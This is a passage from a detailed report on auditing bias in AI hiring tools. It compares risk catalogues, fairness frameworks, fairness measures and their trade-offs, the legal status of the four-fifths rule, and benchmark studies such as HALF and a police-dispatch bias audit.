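That last figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The categories overlap, so a reviewer shown GPT-4o's choice could easily accept it as reasonable even if they would have picked a different one on their own. The broad pattern in the results should hold at an error rate of about 15%, but small differences between categories may not.

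Rao and colleagues compared these risks with the harms in 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
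| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The researchers' risks, taken from an earlier version of the MIT repository with 967 entries, were distributed differently. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of them, malicious use 17%, privacy and security 12%, and overreliance and loss of agency 7%. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups pay too little attention to misinformation and to malicious use such as fraud and manipulation, and that developers also overlook privacy and security. They regard the researchers' interest in society-wide harms as foresight, because these harms take years to appear and seldom make the news.

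The percentages in the developers' column are based on all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, so a warning on one popular model counts again each time someone adapts the model and keeps the card. The incidents come from media reports. Journalists can see a fake video of a politician, or an image search for chief executives that returned 11 rows of men before the first female result, a Barbie doll. But an applicant who never gets an interview usually doesn't know that software was involved, so the 27% could easily be too low for the kind of discrimination that matters in hiring.

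A bias auditor can learn more from how the risks are worded than from the totals. Developers mention bias more than any other risk, but many entries are as vague as "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Others are precise enough to test, such as a bias towards female anime characters. Each entry is tied to a named model, unlike those in the other catalogues. Rao and colleagues argue that any description of a risk should at least specify the situation in which harm might occur, because otherwise a single risk can cover many harms of very different severity.

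### Risk Cards

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed Risk Cards in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They considered taxonomies too broad for assessing a particular use of a language model, and model cards too narrow, because many models share the same risks. Each Risk Card describes one risk in enough detail for people to look for it in different systems.

The card's writer names and defines the risk, places it in existing taxonomies, and gives evidence that it has caused harm or a realistic scenario in which it could. The writer must also state who could suffer which kind of harm, choosing from five groups: the model's provider, developers, people who read the output, people who publish it, and outside groups that the text describes. The types of harm include representational and allocational harm, unequal quality of service, and legal trouble. Another field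 describes what has to happen before anyone is harmed. The card ends with a sample prompt and a real output.

The example card on hate speech lists risks of psychological harm to readers, social harm to the targeted group, and legal harm to the publisher. The text alone can harm readers and the targeted group, but the publisher is at risk only after publishing it without disavowing it.

A card for the screening tool could pair applicants who have taken a childcare break with the loss of an opportunity, and list among the conditions for harm that recruiters stop reading after the first page. That comes close to a harm hypothesis, and nothing in the MIT or IBM entries does. But Derczynski and colleagues want writers to keep the conditions generic and avoid naming particular technologies or groups, so that others can reuse the card. A reusable card would probably describe "applicants with gaps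 in employment" and "a ranked list", and the retail chain would have to add its own facts back.

The deployer, or an auditor working for it, also has to describe the application, fix the model version and settings, select the cards that apply, and choose assessors who know the subject and have no stake in the result. The assessors then try to provoke the harmful behaviour by hand. Derczynski and colleagues are deliberately vague about how, to avoid limiting what assessors try, but they ask for a record of how many tests the assessors ran and which prompts failed to produce anything harmful.

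The format has no field for a metric. Derczynski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that automated scoring makes mistakes, works badly in languages with little data and goes out of date. For instance, some filters treated every message containing "toot" as profane, which caused problems when people used them on posts from the social network Mastodon. They also worry that assessors who only read scores stop learning how a model fails. These are good reasons for having people read the output, but weaker ones for leaving a number out of a bias audit, where the finding is a difference between groups. One mother's unfair score shows that the tool can go wrong, but not that it marks down childcare breaks in general.

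### Matching past incidents to a new product

A team with a new product could also ask what has gone wrong with similar ones. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that searches for relevant incidents automatically. The system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt.

GPT-4o first describes each product and incident on eight dimensions: type of technology, model class, field of application, deployment setting, scale, target users, mode of interaction and type of output. RiskLens then scores every incident for a given product:

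score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that dimension and 0 if they don't, and s measures how similar the two descriptions are as text. The β values are weights the system learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A match on type of technology adds the most to the total (1.178), followed by field of application (1.058). A match on target users adds 0.650. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores, along with invented scenarios for the product, risk ratings and suggested safeguards.

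To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that uses only text similarity. They had GPT-4o judge which of two incidents was more relevant to a product, without telling it which method had chosen each one.

| Test | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|
| 50 products kept out of training | 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%) |
| 150 products from the following 20 months | 128 of 150 pairs (85.3%) |
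| After adding 13 dimensions, with revised criteria for the judge | 224 of 245 pairs (91.4%) |

The result for later products is encouraging because the mix of technology had changed, with autonomous agents rising from 1% of products to 18%. The 91.4% is less impressive than it looks because Tang and colleagues took both the extra dimensions and the judge's new criteria from the same user study, so the judge was assessing qualities they had just built into the ranking.

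A bigger worry is that GPT-4o both supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens and judged the results. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified those judgments. They matched GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs, which is decent, but both researchers were members of the team. The win rates also measure only which of two incidents was better, so the winning incident may still be of little use.

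The user study had 21 participants, all familiar with AI. Each wrote a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and rigour. The study had no control group, and people who spend an hour or two improving a plan usually think it has improved, so the higher ratings may not be due to RiskLens.

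There is little evidence on bias in particular. One of the 13 added dimensions records which vulnerable groups an incident affected, but it ranks only 15th of the 21 by weight. Tang and colleagues also describe a case in which the simpler method did better. For a business analytics product, it returned an insurer's use of AI to deny patients care, while RiskLens returned a complaint about ChatGPT's use of conversations for training. The insurance case would be more useful to a hiring auditor because it involves an automated decision that deprives someone of a benefit. This is a single example, and RiskLens may do better on hiring software.

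Even a well-chosen incident only suggests a risk to investigate. If RiskLens found an earlier recruitment tool that had marked down women, the retail chain would still have to work out whether its own tool could do the same. Tang and colleagues point out that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would interrupt a particular failure. The chain might list "a recruiter reviews the ranking" as its safeguard, but an auditor would need to see how many applications from the second page led to an interview.

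## Bias frameworks: goals, sources of bias and measures

The retail chain might learn from a catalogue entry or an old incident that it should check how its tool treats childcare breaks, but it would still have to work out how to organise the check and which number to calculate. Bias frameworks are meant to help with both. Some are processes for managing risk, some are accounts of where bias comes from, and others are lists of harms or measures.

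### Processes, sources and menus

The best-known process is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2023) published for voluntary use. It has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and likely impacts), Measure, and Manage (acting on the results). Several outcomes under Map and Measure are close to what an auditor needs. Under these outcomes, the organisation documents a system's purposes, users and settings, and the likelihood and size of each impact. It chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records any risk it can't or won't measure. It also connects its measurement approach to the deployment context.

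The NIST framework nearly connects a system's use to the bias measure reported for it, but a step is missing. Under Measure, organisations evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", yet none of the outcomes under Map mentions either. A team could describe the store-manager jobs, list "harm to applicants" as an impact, and then report whichever fairness score it liked. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

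ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is closer to the standards companies use for quality management. An outside body can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI systems in general, so a certified vendor could still sell a screening tool that marks down applicants who took childcare breaks.

Other documents mainly explain where bias arises. NIST's Special Publication 1270 describes three categories of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. In the screening tool, systemic bias might come from a chain that seldom promoted people who had taken time off. Computational and statistical bias might come from training data that includes too few such people. Human-cognitive bias might come from a recruiter who trusts the ranking more than the applications. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from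 2021, also describes sources of bias, along with common fairness measures. IEEE 7003-2024 is a standard for handling bias throughout a system's life, and its users keep a "bias profile" of what they considered and decided.

An account of the sources of bias is most useful after a bad test result, when someone has to find the cause. It doesn't identify who gets hurt, but an organisation could use the taxonomy of harms that Renee Shelby and colleagues published in 2023 for that. The taxonomy includes allocational and representational harms and adds three other types: worse service for some groups, harm to relations between people, and harm to society at large.

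| Document | What an organisation has to produce | What it has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing by law; users document context, impacts, measurement methods and results | The bias to look for, the metric and the threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, and a list of chosen controls with reasons | How to measure bias in a particular system, and how much to accept |
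| NIST's Special Publication 1270 | Nothing | Which sources of bias apply, and what to do about them |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nothing, since technical reports contain no requirements | Which of the measures to use |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | A bias profile, kept up to date | How much bias is acceptable |
| Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy | Nothing | Which harms apply, and how to measure them |

### Four fairness measures

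Every document in the table leaves the organisation to choose a measure or a limit. Four measures come up repeatedly. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that an applicant would do the job well, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool puts the applicant forward for interview, S is the tool's score and A is the applicant's group.

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The tool puts forward the same share of each group, whatever the applicants' qualifications.
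- **Equal opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Good candidates have the same chance in each group, so the false negative rates are equal.
- **Calibration:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a. Of the applicants who score 0.8, 80% would do the job well, and this is true in each group.
- **Impact ratio:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m), where m is the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

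Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal false positive rates. Definitions vary slightly between writers, so an auditor should record each measure's formula as well as its name. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses a looser form of calibration, in which a given score must correspond to the same outcome rate in each group but need not equal that rate.

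### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for store-manager jobs. In group A, 500 would do the job well, compared with 320 in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B have run a shop before. These shares, 50% and 32%, are the groups' base rates. The tool gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and recruiters interview everyone who gets 0.8.

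| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 would do well | 200, of whom 160 would do well |
| Applicants who score 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 would do well | 800, of whom 160 would do well |
| Share of the group interviewed | 50% | 20% |
| Good candidates missed (false negative rate) | 20% | 50% |
| Weak candidates interviewed (false positive rate) | 20% | 6% |

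The tool is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of doing well, and 0.2 means a 20% chance. But a good candidate from group B is far more likely not to get an interview than one from group A, and the impact ratio is 20/50, or 0.4.

The chain could equalize the false negative rates by also interviewing 480 randomly chosen low scorers from group B. About 96 of them would do well, so the false negative rate in group B would fall to 20%, the same as in group A. But 62% of weak candidates in group B would then get an interview, compared with 20% in group A, and only 38% of the people interviewed from group B would do well, compared with 80% from group A, which recruiters would soon notice. The chain would also be interviewing 68% of group B and 50% of group A, for an impact ratio of 0.74, with group A at a disadvantage.

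In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that, except in two special cases, no score can satisfy three conditions at once: calibration within each group, equal average scores for good candidates across groups, and equal average scores for weak candidates across groups. They describe the last two as generalisations of equal false negative and false positive rates.

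A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its good candidates and x the average score of its weak ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group must equal p:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every good candidate scores 1 and every weak one scores 0, which makes the division impossible. In the example, good candidates average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

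The theorem grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides examined different conditions, so both findings could be true.

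Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to settle such conflicts. The choice of measure depends on which mistake hurts people more. A false positive from COMPAS could help keep someone who would not have offended again in jail. A false positive from the screening tool wastes half an hour of a recruiter's time, while a false negative denies a good candidate the chance of a job. For the retail chain, comparing false negative rates therefore makes more sense than checking calibration. But the comparison requires a reliable way to tell who would have done the job well, which the chain lacks for applicants it never hired.

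### The four-fifths threshold

Demographic parity and the impact ratio don't require a judgment about who is qualified. The 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer can then try to show that the selection procedure is a valid way to choose people for the job.

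A fixed cut-off works badly for small groups. If recruiters interview half of the group with the highest interview rate and four out of ten women with a childcare break, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8. If they interview one fewer of these women, it drops to 0.6. Ferrara argues that auditors should replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical test suited to the size of the group, and admit when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

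The threshold's legal footing has also weakened. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main reason is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race. The chain's extra interviews for group B would be an example if the groups were racial. The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow claims over unequal results, but only where the results point strongly to intentional discrimination and claimants show which specific practice caused the gap.

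The guidelines were still in effect on June 9, 2026, the date of that opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Reed Smith, in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, expects some employers to be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations because federal enforcement is now unlikely.

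An auditor can still use the impact ratio, since it is only a division. But the federal guidelines are no longer much of a reason to set the limit at 0.8. The auditor would have to explain why a gap of that size matters for these jobs and applicants.

### Bouchard's decision framework

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, comes closer than the general standards to telling an organisation which measure to use. Bouchard works at CVS Health, an American health company, and wrote the framework for uses of large language models. It applies to a "use case", meaning one model together with the kind of prompts it will receive. The organisation answers three questions:

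1. Is the task to generate text, to classify things or to recommend them?
2. Do the prompts mention protected attributes such as sex or race? If they don't, the use case satisfies what researchers call fairness through unawareness.
3. What do the people with a stake in the system care about? They might want equal selection rates, for example, or equal error rates.

The retail chain's tool writes a summary of each applicant, which is text generation. Bouchard would test the summaries for toxic language and stereotypes. If the applications contain words such as "she" or "father" and the summaries shouldn't depend on them, the chain would also run a counterfactual test. Software swaps the gendered words in each application, the model summarises both versions, and the chain measures how similar the summaries are. For measures that match words, Bouchard advises masking gendered words in the summaries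 before comparing them, so that a harmless change from "his" to "her" doesn't count as a difference. The counterfactual test could well expose a model that describes men as leaders and women as supportive colleagues.

The ranking is harder to place. Bouchard mentions screening job applicants as an example of decision support that can cause allocational harm, which belongs with classification, but also describes recommendation as ranking items such as products or candidates. The answer changes the test completely:

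| If the chain treats the ranking as | Bouchard's next question | Resulting measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Should selection rates be equal? | If yes, demographic parity or the ratio of two groups' selection rates |
| Classification | If error rates matter instead, does selection help people or punish them? | For help, gaps in false negatives; for punishment, gaps in false positives |
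| Recommendation | Do prompts mention protected attributes, and should the ranking ignore them? | If both, the similarity of the rankings before and after swapping the words |
| Recommendation | The same question, but the vendor has removed names and gendered words | None |

Bouchard gives applicant screening as a case where equal selection rates are appropriate, so the first row is probably intended for the chain. The last row is easy to choose by mistake. "Career break for childcare" contains no gendered word, so a vendor that had removed names and pronouns could call the tool a recommender and conclude that it needed no fairness test, even though the tool could still be marking down mostly women. An auditor would want to see the answer to the first question and the reason for it, but the framework produces a set of measures without recording how the organisation chose them.

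Bouchard tested the text-generation part on 25 use cases, pairing each of five models from OpenAI and Google, all since superseded, with each of five sets of prompts. Each use case had about 25,000 responses. GPT-4o produced toxic text in 18.1% of its responses to prompts chosen to provoke it and 0.3% of its responses to mild ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced stereotypes in 28.4% of its responses to prompts that invited them and 5.0% of its responses to the mild prompts.

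Bouchard concludes that risk consistently varies more between sets of prompts than between models, but the results don't support so strong a claim. On the provocative prompts, toxicity ranged from 18.1% to 64.5% across the five models, a wider spread than GPT-4o showed across all five sets. The results do show that a good score on one set of prompts is weak evidence about another, which is what matters to an employer relying on somebody else's benchmark. However, the prompts came from academic datasets, and Bouchard didn't run experiments on classification or recommendation, the parts of the framework a hiring auditor needs most. For those, Bouchard refers users to established measures.

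Bouchard and four co-authors released free software for running the tests, which they describe in *LangFair* (2025) as designed for systems that require governance audits. An auditor could rerun the calculations if the chain kept its prompts and responses. The software works from the model's output, so it can't show whether recruiters read past the first page. Bouchard sets no thresholds and encourages organisations to agree on them with experts and the communities affected. A file built this way would record a use, a measure and perhaps a limit, but the stakeholders' view of who loses what would go unrecorded.

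### The UK government's risk matrix

The UK Government's *LLM Bias* is guidance for teams that build or run systems based on large language models. Its risk matrix starts from how the system is used, as Bouchard's framework does, but leads to a list of required safeguards and tests. The team first answers four questions and takes the highest risk level that applies.

| Question | Starting level if yes |
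|---|---|
| Does the output influence decisions such as employment screening, loans or medical triage? | High |
| Is the content public-facing? | High |
| Does the output reach external users? | Medium |
| Is the application internal only? | Low |

Only the chain's recruiters see the screening tool's output, so it is an internal application. It also influences who gets a job, so it starts at high.

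Next the team checks for content that tends to produce more bias: age, socioeconomic matters, political topics and open-ended output. Any of these raises the level one step. The tool writes free-text summaries, so it moves from high to critical, the top level. A version that only gave scores might stay at high, unless the team decided that dates on an application reveal age. The UK Government attributes the triggers to multiple studies but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether they apply to hiring.

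In the last step, the team looks up what its level requires. At the high level, the mitigations include human involvement in decisions and counterfactual tests. The evaluations include field-specific tests, tests of combined groups such as older women, and a regulatory compliance audit. At the critical level, the team adds mandatory human approval, a way for users to appeal, a complete audit trail, a bias impact assessment for each release, and a monthly external audit. A team whose chain met all these requirements would have far more to show an auditor than most developers put in a model card.

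However, the matrix doesn't connect the risk to a measure. "Domain-specific tests" could mean comparing matched applications with and without a childcare break, or almost anything else to do with recruitment. Its most specific tests appear at the medium level, where the team runs the BBQ benchmark and two scores for gendered or stereotyped language. Mitigations at each level include all those from the level below, but the evaluations column has no such note, so a team at the critical level can't be sure whether it still has to run BBQ. In any case, BBQ wouldn't show how the tool ranks people.

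The government's guidance describes demographic parity and equal opportunity separately from the risk levels. The government defines equal opportunity as consistent error rates across groups, which is closer to equalized odds, so two teams could calculate different things. It warns that the measures often conflict, and it requires organisations to set their own limits, map them to regulations and record the rationale, including the trade-offs they considered and who approved the result. Teams should also version-control the settings that block a release alongside the model's code.

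This is the most useful part for an auditor, who could find out which limit applied to the January version of the tool, who agreed to it and why. But the rationale covers only the limit. The chain could satisfy the guidance by writing that its head of recruitment accepted a five-percentage-point gap between men's and women's selection rates, in line with company policy. Nobody would have recorded that qualified women lose interviews because of childcare breaks, and the selection rate for all women might not show it.

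### Why general frameworks leave the measure open

General frameworks leave so much undecided for a good reason. NIST argues that people in different cultures see fairness differently, that fairness standards may shift with the application, and that trade-offs depend on the values at stake in each setting. Bouchard's examples support this. Equal selection rates may be right for job applicants, but a model that predicts disease should not predict the same rate in every group if the true rates differ.

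The impossibility result strengthens the case for general wording. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no system can have both calibration and equal error rates, so a standard that required both everywhere would be impossible to meet in those cases. Requiring only one of them would impose the same choice of harm on courts, clinics and shops. Fixed numbers carry risk too, as employers who built their checks around the four-fifths rule are finding out. General wording also lets a framework last for years while the systems it covers change.

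All of this justifies leaving the answer open, but it is a weaker reason not to require each organisation to record its answer and the harm that led to it. That requirement would work in any sector, and NIST already comes close by asking organisations to connect their measurement approach to the deployment context. The retail chain could explain in a short paragraph that good candidates who have taken a childcare break may lose interviews, so it compares false negative rates for people with and without a break. It could add that it does not rely on calibration because a calibrated tool can still miss half the good candidates in one group.

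## Why the three documents do not join into one record

An auditor of the retail chain's screening tool could collect a model card, a risk catalogue and a bias framework. The table shows how much of the four-part record a good example of each would supply.

| Item | Model card | Risk catalogue | Bias framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Partial: intended uses, but not this employer's | Absent: entries apply to AI systems in general | Partial: instructions to describe the context |
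| Bias manifestation | Partial: gaps between groups, if the developer reports them | Partial: a general description, such as unequal treatment | Absent: sources of bias, but not its form in a given system |
| Harm hypothesis | Absent: at most a general warning | Partial: a type of harm, without a particular group or behaviour | Partial: likely impacts, for the organisation to fill in |
| Metric | Present: named measures with results | Absent | Partial: a choice of formulas, usually without a limit |

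The three documents do not combine into a claim about women who took childcare breaks, even though each row has at least one "partial" or "present". The metric in the card might be a BBQ score for the underlying model, the harm in the catalogue would be unfair decisions by any AI system, and the framework would leave the context for the chain to fill in.

### Different subjects and different authors

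Developers describe a trained model in a model card, catalogue compilers list types of risk, and standards bodies and governments set out principles and procedures in bias frameworks. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes the gap between model cards and deployment checks as a difference in purpose, not a deficiency.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 may still be unable to trace the evidence behind a particular output. An auditor would have similar difficulty tracing the evidence behind a single rejected application.

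Even two frameworks can be hard to match. Compliance teams use crosswalks, tables that pair one framework's requirements with another's. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), most crosswalks do not adequately account for differences in legal status, in what each framework governs and in how it defines risk, so a pairing can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a vendor might answer a legal requirement about one hiring product with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the company's AI management system rather than that product.

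Nobody at the retail chain wrote any of the three documents. Mökander and colleagues note that one company typically trains and releases a large model, that others adapt it, and that nobody has settled how to divide responsibility for harm among them. The developer therefore often doesn't know how the model is deployed. Even system cards mostly focus on the model, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). For an assistant that searches a company's files, the permissions on those files can matter more than the model.

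Missing context can also change how people judge the same output. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) tested health and finance advice from three language models. Evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated identical answers as significantly safer than evaluators who did. The study was about safety, but a developer is in a similar position when judging a summary of a job applicant without knowing what recruiters use it for.

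*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) concludes that people in different roles have to identify risks at different stages, and that some risks don't belong to any one component or stage. Someone then has to combine their findings. The auditing firm Eticas argues in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check fairness before deployment. Eticas bases this on its audit experience and gives no figures there, but the explanation fits the chain's situation, where the vendor and the employer could each assume that the other had run the test.

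### Different dates and no common identifiers

A framework may be several years old when a developer releases a model, and the chain may start using the model months later. The vendor can then change the prompts or the model while the chain's file stays the same. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls this code–document drift. It recommends tying documentation to specific versions of the code, data, model and settings, and cites DocML, a tool that reminds developers to document their work as they go. That would help the vendor, but a reminder in a programmer's notebook can't record a change in how recruiters use the ranking.

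Model documentation is also scattered across white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts (*AI Transparency Atlas*, 2025), and it is often not updated when the model changes.

Shared identifiers would make these pieces easier to join, and IBM's risk catalogue already has some. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that Eticas also encodes its taxonomy in a machine-readable format, while MIT provides a spreadsheet and many specialised taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. Bagehorn and colleagues built tools around IBM's catalogue that let an organisation add its own risks and link them to existing ones. The chain could create an entry for interviews lost after a childcare break and link it to IBM's "decision bias".

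These identifiers connect one type of risk to another. The auditor also needs to connect a risk to the January version of the screening tool, the store-manager jobs and a file of test results, but the three kinds of document share no identifier that does this.

### Reading all three together

It may seem fussy to want one record for bias, since auditors combine sources as part of their job. *PASTA* (2026) states that most regulatory audits of AI systems already depend on documents as their main evidence, and financial auditors don't expect a company to put its invoices and bank statements in a single file.

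An auditor who reads all three documents will ask better questions than one who reads only the model card, but still has to decide which entries belong together. A financial auditor can match an invoice to a payment because both show an amount, a date and a supplier. A model card and a catalogue entry have no such details in common. One auditor might pair "decision bias" with the interview rate of qualified women who took a childcare break, while another might reasonably pair it with the wording of the summaries. Unless the auditor writes down the pairing and the reason for it, a reviewer can't tell which harm the auditor was using the number to test for.

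*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) automates some of this reading. It draws on the 2,672 model cards behind the AI Model Risk Catalog and on 649 real incidents. For a given model, it produces a report with example uses, the risks of each use and ways to reduce them. The team asked 50 AI developers to argue for adopting a model in a high-risk hiring application, and 74% preferred the report to an ordinary model card. In a later study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for media tasks. They gave better explanations and decided more cautiously with the report.

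Combining documents therefore helps people think about risks. But the studies measured preferences and explanations, so they don't show whether the predicted risks occur in the models. The report also covers only risks and mitigations, so someone would still have to choose and run a test.

A suitable test can be hard to find. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on large language models and found that they often couldn't use publicly available instruments for measuring representational harms. Some instruments didn't measure what the interviewees needed, and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from using others. An auditor of the screening tool's summaries could run into both problems.

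An auditor can join the three documents by gathering the missing facts, writing the harm hypothesis and running a suitable test. But this work creates a record that the documents did not contain, and the next reviewer needs to be able to see it.

### Twelve tests and eight models in HALF

The missing links would matter less if bias in one setting reliably predicted bias in others, because a general score from a model card could then be used for hiring too. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight language models, all since superseded, using 12 datasets based on realistic uses in nine areas, including medicine, law, recruitment and translation.

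The recruitment test used 500 cases made by pairing CVs with job descriptions from a technology jobs platform. Demographic clues were removed from each CV, and six versions were made with opening phrases such as "Arab female software engineer". The models had to admit or reject each candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 9.1% of its decisions when only the phrase changed, while the smallest Llama model changed 37.0%.

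Mekky and colleagues converted each test result into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means fairer. The table gives some of these scores.

| Model | Recruitment | Causes of mental distress | Court judgments | Film recommendations | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
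| Llama 1B | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

GPT-4.1 had the best score of all eight models for film recommendations and the worst for identifying the causes of mental distress. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't transfer predictably between areas.

Some pairs of tests in their data agree more closely. Across the eight models, BBQ scores have a correlation of about 0.88 with recruitment scores, but about −0.86 with court judgment scores. A vendor that relied on BBQ to rank these models would have had a fairly accurate ranking for recruitment and a very inaccurate one for legal work, and could have found that out only by running the other tests. Eight models are too few to show that either pattern would hold for newer ones.

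The small Llama models look fair on court judgments partly because they perform badly for every group. Llama 1B's performance score is at most about 15 out of 100 for any characteristic tested, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. Claude's scores range from 59 to 68.

All the scores are relative. Mekky and colleagues calculate each one by comparing a model's result with the average for the eight models, using a formula that turns an average result into 0.5. A recruitment score of 0.71 therefore means that the model was less affected by demographic phrases than most of the eight, not that it is fair enough to use. Adding a ninth model would change the score.

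### The 3:2:1 harm weights

Mekky and colleagues also combine the 12 scores into a single number, which gives more weight to tests in areas where bias could do more damage:

HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here s is a model's score on a test and w is the weight of that test. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count as severe and have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. The researchers assigned the weights by considering whether people can reverse the harm, whether it falls on vulnerable groups and how quickly it happens.

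It makes sense to take a lost job more seriously than a slanted news summary. The exact ratio is much harder to defend, and Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that it involves value judgments. They invite users to change it, and say that translation should move up to severe if the text is, for example, a patient's medical instructions.

The number of datasets also affects the result. Six of the 12 are in the severe group, so that group determines two-thirds of the total. Medicine and recruitment are both "severe", but medicine has twice the influence because it has two datasets and recruitment has one.

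The paper overstates how much the weights change the ranking. It reports that GPT-4.1 falls from second place without weights to fourth with them, but its "unweighted" totals match the models' BBQ scores, not their averages across all 12 tests. Using those averages, GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights, and the main change is that o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini swap second and third place.

For the retail chain, the recruitment result is more useful than the total, but it still doesn't show who is disadvantaged, because the score counts a change from "reject" to "admit" the same as the reverse. None of the phrases mentions a childcare break. The chain would need its own matched applications and a measure that shows which group benefits.

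### Police dispatch in English and Mandarin

A system's language is part of its deployment context, and it can change the size of a bias. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models invented emergency calls in English and Mandarin Chinese. The models assigned each call a priority from 1 (no police officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialist response).

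Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of calls, and the two versions in each pair differed in a single detail. In the pairs on religious appearance, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other didn't. In the pairs on race, one version described the suspect as a Black man. The pairs on gender compared a woman with a man in the same role. They ran every version 30 times per model and language, for 19,800 answers, and measured bias as the difference in average priority between the two versions.

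The gap averaged 0.015 priority levels in the six scenarios where violence was under way, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous ones. An agency that tested a model only on obvious emergencies would have found almost no gap.

| Detail that changed | Average gap in English | Average gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
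| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. The overall figures for the two languages are almost the same, but the gender gap is about twice as large in Mandarin and the race gap is about twice as large in English. A buyer who saw only the overall figures might conclude that an English test was good enough for both languages.

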